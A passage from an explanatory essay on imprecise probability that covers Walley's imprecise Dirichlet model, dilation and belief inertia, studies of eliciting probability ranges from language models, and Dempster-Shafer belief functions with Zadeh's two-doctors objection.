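Walley also wanted the answer not to depend on how the outcomes are listed. Suppose the engineer divides failures into cracks and burnouts. Following Laplace's reasoning, she then adds one imaginary crack, one burnout and one survival, and the chance of failure becomes 3/11, or 27%, although the eight trials are the same. Walley's model gives 10% to 30% under either list, as long as *s* stays the same.

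The trials do not determine *s*, and a larger *s* widens the range. For the new component, *s* = 1 gives 11% to 22%, and *s* = 4 gives 8% to 42%. The software guide *Imprecise Dirichlet Model* shows the same effect in Walley's example, where the probability of red runs from 0.143 to 0.286 with *s* = 1 and from 0.125 to 0.375 with *s* = 2. With *s* = 0 it is exactly one in six, the observed frequency.

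One way to choose *s* is to decide which starting assumptions the set should include. The two rivals to Laplace's assumption, which gave 18% and 27%, each carry the weight of three imaginary trials. Their answers fall within the 10% to 30% range for *s* = 2, but the distributions themselves are not in that set. An engineer who considers them reasonable has grounds for *s* = 3, which gives 9% to 36%. The model therefore replaces a judgement about the starting probability with one about how much the starting opinion should count. This is an improvement in one respect, because a larger *s* visibly widens the range, while a different starting probability changes a single number without showing that anyone made a choice. For the older type, any *s* from 1 to 4 gives a range within half a percentage point of 20%.

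### When learning anything widens the range

More trials narrow the engineer's range, but other evidence can widen it. In dilation, learning the answer to a question widens a probability range, whatever the answer is. Roger White, who defends the principle of indifference, used dilation to argue against credal sets.

White picks a claim you know nothing about. If the claim is true, White writes it on the heads side of a fair coin and its denial on the tails side. If it is false, White swaps them. White then paints over the coin's original markings so that you can't tell which side is heads, and tosses it. You see the claim facing up. What is the probability that the coin landed heads?

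The claim is showing if it is true and the coin landed heads, or if it is false and the coin landed tails. For a member of the set that gives the claim probability *x*, these cases have probabilities *x*/2 and (1 − *x*)/2, which add up to 1/2. So the probability of heads, given that the claim is showing, is *x*/2 divided by 1/2, which is *x*. If the denial is showing, the probability of heads is 1 − *x*.

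| Member's probability for the claim | Heads before looking | Heads if the claim shows | Heads if the denial shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Since you know nothing about the claim, your set contains every *x* from 0 to 1. Before you look, every member of the set gives a probability of 1/2. After you look, those probabilities range from 0 to 1, whichever side you see.

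White objects that seeing the claim should not affect your opinion about a fair coin, because you have no idea whether the claim is true. White also appeals to the Reflection Principle, by which your credence now should match the credence you expect to have later. You know in advance that your range for heads will be 0 to 1, so it seems that your range should already be 0 to 1, which is absurd for a coin you know to be fair.

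Joyce denies that the face is irrelevant. If you were sure that the claim was true, seeing the face would tell you that the coin had landed heads, and if you were sure that the claim was false, it would tell you tails. Only a member with *x* = 1/2 treats the face as uninformative, and total ignorance about the claim gives you no reason to single out that member. Joyce distinguishes not knowing how two things are connected from knowing that they are unconnected.

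The answer to the second complaint relies on the distinction between a set and its ranges. Each member satisfies the Reflection Principle. The member with *x* = 0.9, for instance, assigns equal probability to ending at 0.9 and at 0.1, and the average is 0.5. The set also ends up different depending on what you see, because the same member moves to 0.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other, even though the range is the same in both. But Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that combining Joyce's account with the principle can lead to inconsistent beliefs. On Topey's view, defenders of credal sets must either give a strong reason to reject the principle or accept an exact credence in White's case.

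Dilation seems less strange in the factory example. Suppose that half of the older components come from line A and half from line B, and that their overall failure rate is 20%, but nobody has recorded failures by line. Line A's rate could be anything from 0 to 40%, as long as the two lines' rates average 20%. An engineer who picks one of these components at random puts its chance of failure at 20%. If the engineer then learns that it came from line A, the range becomes 0 to 40%, and the same would happen with line B. The range widens even though the engineer has lost no information, because the 20% was an average over two lines and the question is now about one of them. The engineer might even prefer not to find out which line it was, which creates a separate problem about choices.

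White could appeal to indifference again and reply that the engineer should treat the two lines alike and stay at 20%. Doing so is reasonable if the engineer has to name a number, but it doesn't make the two lines equally reliable.

### Independence and dilation

Pedersen and Wheeler think the surprising examples blur different kinds of independence. They begin with a case of Walley's that they consider uncontroversial. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way. Each toss has a probability of exactly 1/2 of landing heads, but the probability that both land heads ranges from 0 to 1/2. After you learn that the second toss landed heads, your probability for heads on the first widens from 1/2 to a range of 0 to 1, because the second may have been arranged to match the first or to differ from it.

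If every member of the set treats two events as independent, learning about one leaves the probability of the other unchanged in every member, so dilation cannot occur. Dilation requires the evidence to make the claim less likely in the members that give the new lower probability, and more likely in those that give the new upper probability. Pedersen and Wheeler proposed an exact test for dilation based on a version of this condition that also covers members close to the two ends. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, proved that their condition is necessary but not sufficient. In their example, a claim's probability starts with a range from 0.25 to 0.625. The set passes the test for one possible piece of evidence, which changes the range to between 0.27 and 0.83. This is not dilation, because the new range doesn't contain the old one.

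Pedersen and Wheeler's treatment of a case like White's is more debatable. Someone tosses a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias, and tells you only whether they match. Pedersen and Wheeler agree with Joyce that the announcement and the fair coin are not independent. But they also show that a set can keep the fair coin at 1/2 after the announcement, even though seeing the fair coin still widens your range for a match. This is possible because, with credal sets, one event can be irrelevant to a second without the second being irrelevant to the first. The drawback is that they have to build the set differently for the two questions.

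They support keeping 1/2 with a series of bets. You win a euro if you correctly guess how the fair coin landed and lose a euro if you guess wrong, but a bet counts only when the two coins land the same way. If you choose each guess by tossing another fair coin, you expect to break even, whatever the bias of the second coin. If you follow any other pattern, an opponent who knows this can choose a bias that ruins you. The argument shows that guessing at random is safe, but it does not show that your evidence supports 1/2, because random guessing breaks even on any bet of this form, including one on which a better-informed person would win money.

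### Changing the rule

Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine two ways to avoid or reduce dilation. One is to restrict which credal sets count as reasonable. For White's coin, that would mean ruling out complete ignorance about the claim, although the example stipulates it. The other is to change the rule for updating. The philosopher Henry Kyburg did this by always using the most precise estimate available. In the factory example, this would mean keeping the 20% and ignoring the line.

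Changing the updating rule can cause worse problems than dilation. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, point out that credal sets have several competing updating rules, which often give incompatible answers. In one puzzle they revisit, a governor has chosen one of three prisoners, A, B and C, at random to pardon. A asks a guard to name one of the other two who will not be pardoned, and the guard truthfully names B. If A is to be pardoned, the guard could have named either B or C, and nobody knows how the guard would choose.

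If the guard names B with probability *q* when A is the one pardoned, then A's chance of the pardon after the guard names B is *q*/(1 + *q*). Conditioning every member of the set therefore widens A's chance from exactly 1/3 to a range from 0 to 1/2. Naming C would have produced the same range, so this is another example of dilation.

A different rule keeps only the members that made the guard's answer most likely. That leaves *q* = 1 if the guard names B and *q* = 0 if the guard names C, and A's chance is exactly 1/2 in both cases. The rule avoids the wide range, but it guarantees a loss. Before the guard speaks, someone who follows it will sell for $20 a ticket that pays $60 if A is pardoned. Afterwards, whichever name the guard gives, the same person will buy the ticket back for $30, losing $10.

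Nobody can exploit a person who conditions every member of the set in this way, provided that the person makes only trades that are acceptable under every member. In *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities*, Wheeler replies to Gong and Meng that the established theory of lower previsions, which starts from the highest prices that someone would pay for gambles, already avoids all of their anomalies except dilation. Dilation therefore seems worth accepting for the sake of consistent updating, though a system that reports only its ranges will sometimes appear to know less after it has learned something.

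### Ranges that never move

A credal set can also fail to respond to evidence at all. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and it affects the vacuous range from 0 to 1. It is easiest to see with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. If some evidence is nine times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, it multiplies the odds for every probability in the set by nine, but the range still runs from 0 to 1.

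A prior range of 0.1 to 0.9 is a range of odds from 1/9 to 9. The evidence multiplies the odds by 9, so they now run from 1 to 81, and the probability runs from 0.5 to about 0.99. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength moves the range to between 0.9 and about 0.999.

If the set contains every probability from 0 to 1, the member at 0 stays at 0 and the member at 1 stays at 1. Leaving out those two members doesn't help, because for every probability between 0 and 1, some other member ends there after the evidence. For example, a member that starts at about 0.001 ends at 0.01. The range is still 0 to 1 after this evidence, and after any finite amount of similar evidence.

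Yet Walley's model began with a range of 0 to 1 for the next component, and eight trials reduced it to between 0.1 and 0.3. The range could narrow this quickly because the starting opinion of every member of the set has the weight of only two trials. Lecture slides from NC State University (2022) aptly call the starting set "almost vacuous". If the engineer also admitted members with a weight of a million trials, the range after 200 failures in 1,000 trials would still run from about 0.0002 to 0.9992. With no limit on the weight, it would remain 0 to 1.

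Walley was not troubled by inertia, writing that a completely vacuous range is a trivial model of complete ignorance and nobody should expect it to be much use in practice, whereas a nearly vacuous one can lead to reasonable conclusions. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes that the vacuous range is never a legitimate state of belief, or at least that we never need it to describe one. Others would drop the members of the set that gave the evidence an extremely low probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has worked out this approach in full, and the example of the prisoners suggests that dropping members needs care.

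Inertia is a more serious problem for anyone who wants the evidence alone to determine the set. Before the first trial, no evidence rules out a failure rate of 90%, or a distribution that puts almost all its probability on that rate. If the set contains all such distributions, the engineer cannot learn the failure rate from any number of trials. The engineer has to exclude some of them in advance, and choosing *s* = 2 does this. So credal sets reduce but don't remove the need for judgements that go beyond the evidence.

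### Width and the amount of evidence

Ranges were originally attractive because they could show how much evidence lies behind an estimate. Walley tentatively suggested using a range's width for this, and it works well in the imprecise Dirichlet model. There the width is *s*/(*N* + *s*), which depends only on *s* and the number of trials, *N*. With *s* = 2, the engineer needs 98 trials to bring the width down to two percentage points.

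Outside that model, the width of a range often doesn't reflect the amount of evidence. The probability for White's coin starts at exactly 1/2 because the coin is symmetric, even if nobody has ever tossed it, and the range is widest after you have learned something. A vacuous range is as wide after a thousand trials as before the first. Evidence for a claim can also widen a range that equally strong evidence against it would narrow. If a claim has a range of 0.01 to 0.1, evidence that is nine times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false moves the range to between 0.08 and 0.5, which is more than four times as wide. Equally strong evidence against the claim narrows the original range to between 0.001 and 0.012.

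Conflicting evidence is another problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two equally reliable witnesses, one saying that a coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails. You have more evidence after hearing them, but your range of probabilities may reasonably be wide.

Walley's model has the opposite fault, since it ignores such conflicts. Suppose that one laboratory tests 50 components and all survive, while another tests 50 and all fail. The model pools the results and gives a range of 49% to 51% for the probability that a component survives. That range would suit 100 similar trials with mixed results, but here it hides the disagreement between the laboratories, which suggests that they tested different products or that one of them made a mistake.

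Even when the trials are all alike, a range is hard to interpret without knowing the method behind it. A customer who hears "10% to 30%" and knows that the engineer used *s* = 2 can work backwards to one failure in eight trials. With *s* = 4, the same range would mean two failures in sixteen. A range elicited from a language model usually comes without the information needed to work backwards in this way.

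## Getting probability ranges out of language models

Researchers get probability ranges from language models in two ways. They ask a model for a lower and an upper probability, or they collect several single probabilities, from different models or from repeated runs of one model, and use the smallest and largest as the ends of the range.

### What a stated range and a spread measure

Suppose the factory asks a model how likely the next component of the new type is to fail. If the model answers "between 10% and 30%", it is reporting on its own state, and the report may misrepresent that state or be badly calibrated, just as a single number may. Now suppose the factory asks three models, and they answer 18%, 20% and 27% because each began from a different one of the three starting assumptions compared earlier. Each model has an exact answer, so the range from 18% to 27% describes the group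 rather than any one model's uncertainty.

A spread can therefore be narrow even when the evidence is thin. If all three models learned Laplace's rule, they will all answer 20%, and the spread will be zero even though the factory has seen only one failure in eight. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses disagreement between models to find knowledge gaps that one model's repeated answers do not reveal. According to the paper, however, disagreement can understate uncertainty when the models share training data or design. Many models learn from much the same public text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

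Repeated runs of one model differ because the software picks each token partly at random, and the settings for that randomness affect how much the outputs vary. Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025), in *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, compared five such settings in four models that wrote stories. The choice of setting accounted for 39% to 72% of what they classed as the models' own uncertainty, as opposed to the variety that the task allows. A probability range from repeated runs depends on the same kind of setting, although their credal sets describe how varied the stories were, not how probable an answer was.

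### The prompts and the coherence check

In work presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, Yang and colleagues tried both methods. To get a range, they asked a model for two probabilities for each candidate answer. The lower is "the smallest probability you consider plausible that the answer is correct", and the upper is the largest the model considers "defensible". To get a spread, they asked several models, or one model several times, for a single probability.

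The researchers wrote two other prompts. One asks for possibility scores, which rate how plausible each answer is and how plausible it is that the right answer is missing from the list. These scores need not add up to 1, so adding an option doesn't lower the others' scores. The other prompt asks how much the model would pay for a bet that returns $1 if an answer is right, and requires the prices to add up to $1. These prices are exact probabilities, and the researchers use them to measure the uncertainty inherent in the question.

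If exactly one of the competing answers is right, their lower probabilities must total at most 1 and their upper probabilities at least 1. Otherwise, no probability distribution fits inside the ranges. A program checks each reply and repeats the request until the reply passes. But Yang and colleagues check only the lower probabilities, because they estimate the overall imprecision as one minus the total of the lower probabilities.

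For the component, ranges of 10% to 30% for failure and 70% to 90% for survival pass the check. The overall imprecision is 1 − (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.2, which is also the width of each range. Ranges of 10% to 30% for failure and 50% to 60% for survival would also pass, although no distribution fits them because the upper probabilities total only 0.9. A model that answered "0 to 1" to every question would pass too. The check catches some arithmetic mistakes, but it cannot show whether a range is as wide as the evidence warrants.

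### Separating noise from ignorance

Yang and colleagues tested whether width tracks missing knowledge by building a puzzle in which they controlled how much the model could know. GPT-5 mini saw pairs of strings and had to work out the rule that turned the first into the second. The rule moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then moved the last letter to the front, so APPLE became RNCCY. The researchers also put some output letters into lower case at random. They accepted any capitalisation as correct, so this noise created many right answers without changing the rule.

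They first gave the model 80 examples and raised the chance of a lower-case letter from 0 to 50%. The uncertainty in the model's single stated confidence and in its bet prices rose roughly in proportion. The width of the stated ranges and the spread over repeated runs stayed about the same. The possibility scores were somewhat more sensitive to the noise.

They then fixed the noise at 25% and varied the number of examples up to 80. As the model saw more examples, its error rate fell and its ranges narrowed with it, but the uncertainty in its single stated confidence stayed high.

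This is good evidence that a range can convey information that a single confidence number leaves out. The range changed with how much the model had yet to learn, while the single number changed with the noise. However, a user may need both, and the result comes from one small model on one artificial puzzle. A second-order probability could also have distinguished these two sources of uncertainty, but the experiment did not include one.

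### Ranges on real questions

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 questions from each of three datasets, with five repeats. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. AmbigQA and MAQA contain factual questions without answer options, and for this test the researchers kept only those with one right answer. They measured how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For ranges, they used the width as the measure of uncertainty.

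| Measure of uncertainty | GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | GPT-5, AmbigQA | Gemini, MMLU-Pro | Gemini, AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single stated confidence | 0.859 | 0.776 | 0.733 | 0.669 |
| The same, after listing four answers | 0.873 | 0.767 | 0.765 | 0.670 |
| Stated range | 0.862 | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.713 |
| Spread over five runs | 0.880 | 0.793 | 0.747 | 0.598 |
| How often sampled answers agree | 0.765 | 0.588 | 0.638 | 0.558 |

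On GPT-5, a range did about as well as a single number. The gap of 0.003 on MMLU-Pro was much smaller than the variation between repeats, and on AmbigQA the single number was slightly ahead. On Gemini, the range did better on all three datasets, by 0.04 to 0.05. Some of that gain may come from the range prompt encouraging the model to consider rival answers, rather than from the range itself. Having Gemini list four answers and give each a single probability closed more than half of the gap on MMLU-Pro, but almost none of it on AmbigQA. The spread over five runs did best on GPT-5, but with Gemini on AmbigQA it did worse than a single stated confidence.

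The test measures only whether wrong answers tend to have wider ranges. A model whose ranges were all ten times too narrow would get the same score, since their ranking by width would not change. The score also treats a range of 5% to 10% and one of 90% to 95% as equally certain, because both are five points wide.

The researchers then looked at whether the ranges could explain which answer a model chose. Under the worst-case rule, a decision maker picks the option whose worst expected result across the credal set is best. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, an answer's worst expected result is its lower probability, so the rule picks the answer with the highest lower probability. On AmbigQA, this rule matched the models' answers more often than rules that pick the answer with the highest upper probability, the highest single probability, or the highest average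 probability over clarified versions of the question.

We can't yet conclude that the models hold credal sets and choose cautiously. When one answer is well ahead, all the rules pick it, so only closer cases can distinguish between the rules. The probabilities also came from different prompts. Even if a model has an exact credence, asking for a lower probability might identify its favourite answer more reliably than asking for a single probability.

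For the most capable models, a range may add little to a single number. Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's degree of belief from many of its reports and decisions, and also tried predicting the other responses from one stated probability alone. In the best models, that one answer gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full inferred belief, but it gave much less in weak models. Their method assumed a single degree of belief in each case, so it could not have detected a credence gap. But if one number already predicts most of what a model will do, a second number cannot improve the predictions much.

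### Stated ranges are often too narrow

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are now well behind the frontier, so their results may not hold for current models. A newer model's results on a related task give reason for caution about stated ranges. *CausalDS* (2026) had models analyse data, estimate the size of causal effects, and give intervals that should contain the true effect 95% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's intervals contained it 46% of the time. Across all the models, 72% of the intervals that missed were centred close to the right value but were too narrow.

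*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that models were severely overconfident in their 95% intervals for population statistics. Conformal prediction largely corrected this. It uses questions with known answers to work out how much wider the intervals must be to contain 95% of those answers, then widens later intervals by the same amount. This works only if the later questions resemble the earlier ones.

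Both results concern ranges for measurable quantities, which are easier to check than ranges of probability because we can look up the true value and see whether the range contains it. Nobody can look up the true probability that one component will fail, so probability ranges need a calibration check on groups of claims. Still, if a model's intervals for population statistics don't reflect its uncertainty, its probability ranges may well be the wrong width too.

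A model might be less overprecise if it had to assign a probability to every interval across the whole range of values. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a psychological study in which this reduced people's overprecision. The factory could, for example, ask a model how probable it is that the new component's failure rate is below 10%, between 10% and 20%, and so on. The reply would be a second-order probability.

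### A credal set made from fine-tuned models

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) derives probability ranges from five versions of a language model instead of asking the model to state them. The researchers started with a model whose weights are openly available and trained five adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust its behaviour. The adapters learned the same task but differed in size, learning speed, the parts of the model they changed, and the random resample of the data they learned from. Because the data do not show which of these choices is best, the researchers treat all five adapted models as members of a credal set, which gives each answer a lower and an upper probability.

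Averaging the members' probabilities is more common, but it loses information about how much they disagree. If one adapter gives an answer 90% and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, the same as if both had given it 50%.

Manchingal and colleagues instead apply a rule called interval dominance. The model returns a single answer only if that answer's lower probability is higher than the upper probability of every rival. Suppose answer A has a range of 50% to 70%. If the only serious rival, B, has a range of 20% to 40%, the model returns only A. If B's range is 20% to 55%, some distribution in the credal set might make B more probable than A, so the model returns both. Interval dominance is the most cautious of the standard rules for choosing with credal sets.

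With only two possible answers, a model following the rule commits to one whenever its range excludes 50%. A model that gives the new component a 10% to 30% chance of failure would therefore answer "it will survive", and so would a model with a narrow range around 20% for the older type. The factory learns from this answer which outcome is more likely, but not how much evidence there is or whether a chance of failure as high as 30% is acceptable.

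The researchers tested versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with seven to nine billion parameters, small models well behind the frontier. On two multiple-choice datasets, the models committed to an answer on 73% to 91% of questions. The paper reports that 89% to 98% of those answers were correct, though its results for individual models range from 90.5% to 98.4%. Averaging the same adapters and answering an equal share of the questions, starting with the most confident, gave accuracy within two percentage points of those results. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having several adapters. With interval dominance, though, nobody has to choose a confidence threshold.

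The models also committed less often when the researchers corrupted the evidence. In one dataset, each question comes with a supporting fact. When the researchers replaced that fact, the models committed on 65–71% of questions, down from 87–92%. The answers they committed to were still correct 89–96% of the time, presumably because the models knew many of them without the fact.

A harder test used free-form questions about a passage. When the researchers swapped the passage for a wrong one, the models committed to answers on 4–8% of questions, down from 31–48%. Only 22–33% of those remaining answers were correct, compared with 91–96% with the right passage. The low accuracy figures are rough because they rest on only 9 to 19 answers per model. The results suggest that the rule removes most unsupported answers but gives little reason to trust those that remain.

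Manchingal and colleagues also checked the ranges against outcomes by grouping the multiple-choice questions by the midpoint of the range for the chosen answer. Accuracy fell within the group's average range in 24 of 30 groups, but many of the ranges were wide enough to make this easy. The six most confident groups, which held most of the questions, had ranges only two to four percentage points wide, and accuracy fell slightly below the range in four of them.

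### How design choices affect the width

Adding an adapter can lower the minimum or raise the maximum, so it can widen the range but never narrow it. In a test with Llama, the share of questions on which the model committed to the first word of an answer fell from 39% with two adapters to 27% with five. Any range between the lowest and highest estimates in a set can widen in the same way. If the factory uses ten models to assess the component instead of three, its range may widen and cannot narrow, although the evidence is still eight trials, so widths are comparable only between sets of the same size.

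Walley's model lets readers calculate the amount of evidence from the width of the range, but a set of adapters does not, even when the size of the set is fixed. All five adapters also share the same underlying model, so a mistake from its original training can appear in all of them, and the range will then be narrow and wrong.

The range also depends on which answers count as the same. For one question about a passage, some adapters favored starting the answer with "special" and others with "Special", so the probability of the lower-case word ranged from 3% to 94%. When the researchers added up the probabilities of complete answers that meant the same thing, every adapter gave that meaning between 78% and 87%. Someone who saw only the first range would have mistaken a difference in capitalization for great uncertainty about the answer.

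### When the question is ambiguous

An unclear question can create a wide range in much the same way. Suppose the factory asks how likely the new component is to fail but leaves out "within a year". A model might say 20% for one year, or nearly 100% for the component's whole life. A range of 20% to 100% would mix the answers to two questions, and more trials would not narrow it. The model could resolve this by asking which period the factory means.

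In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) separate three sources of uncertainty. The model may lack knowledge, in which case it should look the answer up or decline to answer. The question may have several right answers, in which case the model can give any of them. Or the question may be unclear, in which case the model should ask what the user meant. Yang and colleagues' first-order uncertainty covers the last two, because the model cannot remove either by learning more. However, when the question is unclear, the user can often clarify it in one sentence.

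Goloburda and colleagues tested 16 ways of scoring confidence on five models, including GPT-4.1. They wrote 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single right answer, one with several (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one missing information needed to answer. Their measure is 1 if the scores pick out the bad answers perfectly and 0 if they do no better than chance. Stated confidence averaged 0.61 on questions with a single right answer, 0.26 on those with several, and 0.42 on a mixture of clear and unclear questions. None of the 16 methods scored above 0.46 on either the questions with several right answers or the mixture.

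The scores failed in opposite directions on two kinds of question. If a question has ten equally good answers, a model that knows them all may give each a probability of 10%, so repeated samples will differ and the model will look ignorant. When a question was unclear, the models nearly always picked one reading and answered it without asking for clarification. Their samples then tended to agree, which made them look confident. A spread over repeated runs could likewise be too wide for the first kind of question and too narrow for the second.

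A system can also report what type of uncertainty it has. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) tests 18 models, each of which either answers a question or refuses and names the type of uncertainty behind the refusal. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the more evenly a model spread its bet prices over the answers, the more likely the question was to have several valid ones. This measure detected such questions better than asking the model whether the question was ambiguous.

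Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue for measuring ambiguity by comparing the possible readings of a question instead of the answers to it. In "What is the tallest building in the world?", height could be measured to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, but both readings may lead to the same building. A model that is guessing may also give different answers to two wordings of the same question. Their method has a model list the possible readings without answering them. If someone asks when *The Office* ended, for example, the readings include the American and British versions. The method then groups readings that mean the same thing and measures how many distinct ones remain and how evenly they are spread. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.63 at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, compared with 0.61 for methods that compare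 answers. A system with that accuracy would often give a range when it should have asked what the user meant.

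## Belief functions and the Dempster-Shafer theory

The engineer can also reach limits of 10% and 30% without considering any set of probabilities. In the 1960s and 1970s, Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory that starts from how strongly the evidence supports a claim. The theory separates the engineer's evidence into the part that supports "the component will fail", the part that supports "it will survive", and the part that leaves the matter open.

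### Weights on sets of possibilities

The engineer lists the possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, and divides a total weight of 1 among sets of them. The weight on a set is called its mass. Mass on a set with several members supports the set as a whole without favouring any member. For the new component, the engineer puts 0.1 on failure, 0.7 on survival and 0.2 on the pair "fails or survives". The engineer could get these figures by counting each of the eight trials as 0.1 and leaving the remaining 0.2 on the pair.

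The belief in a claim is the total mass on sets that guarantee it. Its plausibility is the total mass on sets compatible with it, which equals one minus the belief that the claim is false.

| | Mass | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Survives | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Fails or survives | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The beliefs in failure and survival add up to 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is mass that the evidence is too weak to divide between them. For the older type, the same method leaves only 0.002 undivided. Before any trials, all the mass is assigned to the two outcomes jointly, so failure has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

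Masses are more useful when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose an alarm detects failures but does not distinguish a crack from a burnout. The engineer might put a mass of 0.6 on "crack or burnout" and 0.4 on the full list of crack, burnout and survival. The belief in failure is then 0.6, while the beliefs in a crack and in a burnout are both 0. A single probability distribution that gave failure 0.6 would have to split the 0.6 between the two causes, although the alarm provides no basis for doing so.

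### Splitting the undivided mass to place a bet

Someone who has to bet on the component needs a single number. Philippe Smets proposed holding and combining evidence as belief functions, and turning them into probabilities only when a decision has to be made. To get the probabilities, he split each mass equally among the members of its set. Failure gets half of the undivided 0.2 in addition to its own 0.1, so its probability is 0.2, the same as under Laplace's rule.

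Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale (2026), in *Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification*, list Smets's step among several ways to reduce imprecise beliefs to one probability, and point out that every such reduction discards some of the uncertainty. Here Smets's step makes the two component types look alike again, at 20% each. Like Laplace's rule, the equal split depends on how the engineer lists the outcomes. If cracks and burnouts are listed separately, failure receives two thirds of the undivided mass and its betting probability rises to 23%.

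### The same limits with a different meaning

An engineer whose credal set for failure runs from 10% to 30% regards every probability in that range as compatible with the evidence. In Dempster-Shafer theory, a belief of 0.1 measures the evidence for failure, and a plausibility of 0.3 is what remains after subtracting the evidence for survival from 1. The engineer can report both numbers without holding that every probability between them is compatible with the evidence, or that any of those probabilities is correct.

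The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that every belief function gives the lower probabilities of some credal set. But some credal sets have lower probabilities that no belief function can match. Suppose an engineer is sure only that none of three outcomes has a probability above 1/2. Any two outcomes together then have a lower probability of 1/2, while each outcome alone has a lower probability of 0. A belief function could match these values only by putting a mass of 1/2 on each of the three pairs, but that totals 1.5, and the masses must add up to 1.

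The component has only two outcomes, so either approach can produce any range. The choice matters when new evidence arrives, because Dempster and Shafer's method of combining separate bodies of evidence differs from conditioning a set of probabilities.

### Dempster's rule

Suppose the factory also has a test rig, which has a 50% chance of working. Its signal is always right if the rig works and carries no information if it is broken. The rig signals that the component will fail. This second source puts a mass of 0.5 on failure and 0.5 on the undivided pair.

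Dempster's rule pairs each set from the first source with each set from the second, multiplies their masses, and assigns the product to the set of possibilities they share.

| | Rig: fails (0.5) | Rig: undivided (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials: fails (0.1) | 0.05 to failure | 0.05 to failure |
| Trials: survives (0.7) | 0.35 in conflict | 0.35 to survival |
| Trials: undivided (0.2) | 0.10 to failure | 0.10 to the pair |

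"Survives" and "fails" cannot both be true, so 0.35 of the mass is in conflict. The rule discards this mass and divides the rest by 0.65 so the total is 1 again. The new masses are about 0.308 on failure, 0.538 on survival and 0.154 on the pair. The belief in failure rises from 0.1 to 0.308, and its plausibility from 0.3 to 0.462. The calculation also lowers the chance that the rig works from 50% to 23%, which is sensible because its signal conflicts with most of the trials.

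Someone with a credal set would need to know how often a broken rig signals failure. If it always does, the signal is twice as likely for a component that will fail as for one that will survive, and conditioning moves the range from 10–30% to 18–46%. Dempster's rule gives 31–46%. The lower ends differ because Dempster's rule moves half of the undivided mass to failure, while the credal set still includes a probability that started at 10%. If nobody knows how a broken rig behaves, the credal range runs from 18% to 100%. Dempster's rule gives a narrower range without using this information, so its extra precision needs some other justification.

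The order of the steps also matters. Combining the two sources and then applying Smets's betting step gives a 38% probability of failure. Applying the betting step to the trials first, and then combining the resulting 20% with the rig's evidence, gives 33%. An AI system that reports only its betting probability therefore omits information that a user would need to combine the report with other evidence.

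### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, made the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. In his example, two doctors examine the same patient. One assigns a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and multiplying their masses for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and rescales the tumour's mass to 1, so a diagnosis that both doctors thought only 1% likely becomes certain.

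Defenders answer that the result follows from the inputs. The first doctor ruled out concussion by giving it a plausibility of zero, and the second did the same for meningitis. If both are completely reliable, only the tumour is left. Multiplying the doctors' figures as ordinary probabilities, starting from equal priors, also makes the tumour certain. On this view, the mistake is treating two doctors who contradict each other as infallible.

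Shafer's remedy is to discount each source by moving some of its mass to the full list of possibilities. A doubt of only 1% about each doctor is enough to remove the absurd result. Others changed the combination rule instead: Ronald Yager moved all the conflicting mass to the full list, and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade moved each piece of it to the set containing the two conflicting diagnoses.

| | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Undivided |
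|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, with 1% doubt about each doctor | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Yager's rule | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Dubois and Prade's rule | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Plain average | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0 |

Yager's rule leaves the hospital with almost no information about the diagnosis. Dubois and Prade's rule leaves just as much belief unassigned to any single diagnosis, but puts 0.98 of it on "meningitis or concussion", which better summarizes what the doctors think. Averaging looks reasonable here, but it doesn't strengthen belief when sources agree. If two separate rigs, each with a 50% chance of working, both report a failure, the average belief in failure is still 0.5. Dempster's rule raises it to 0.75, the chance that at least one of the rigs works.

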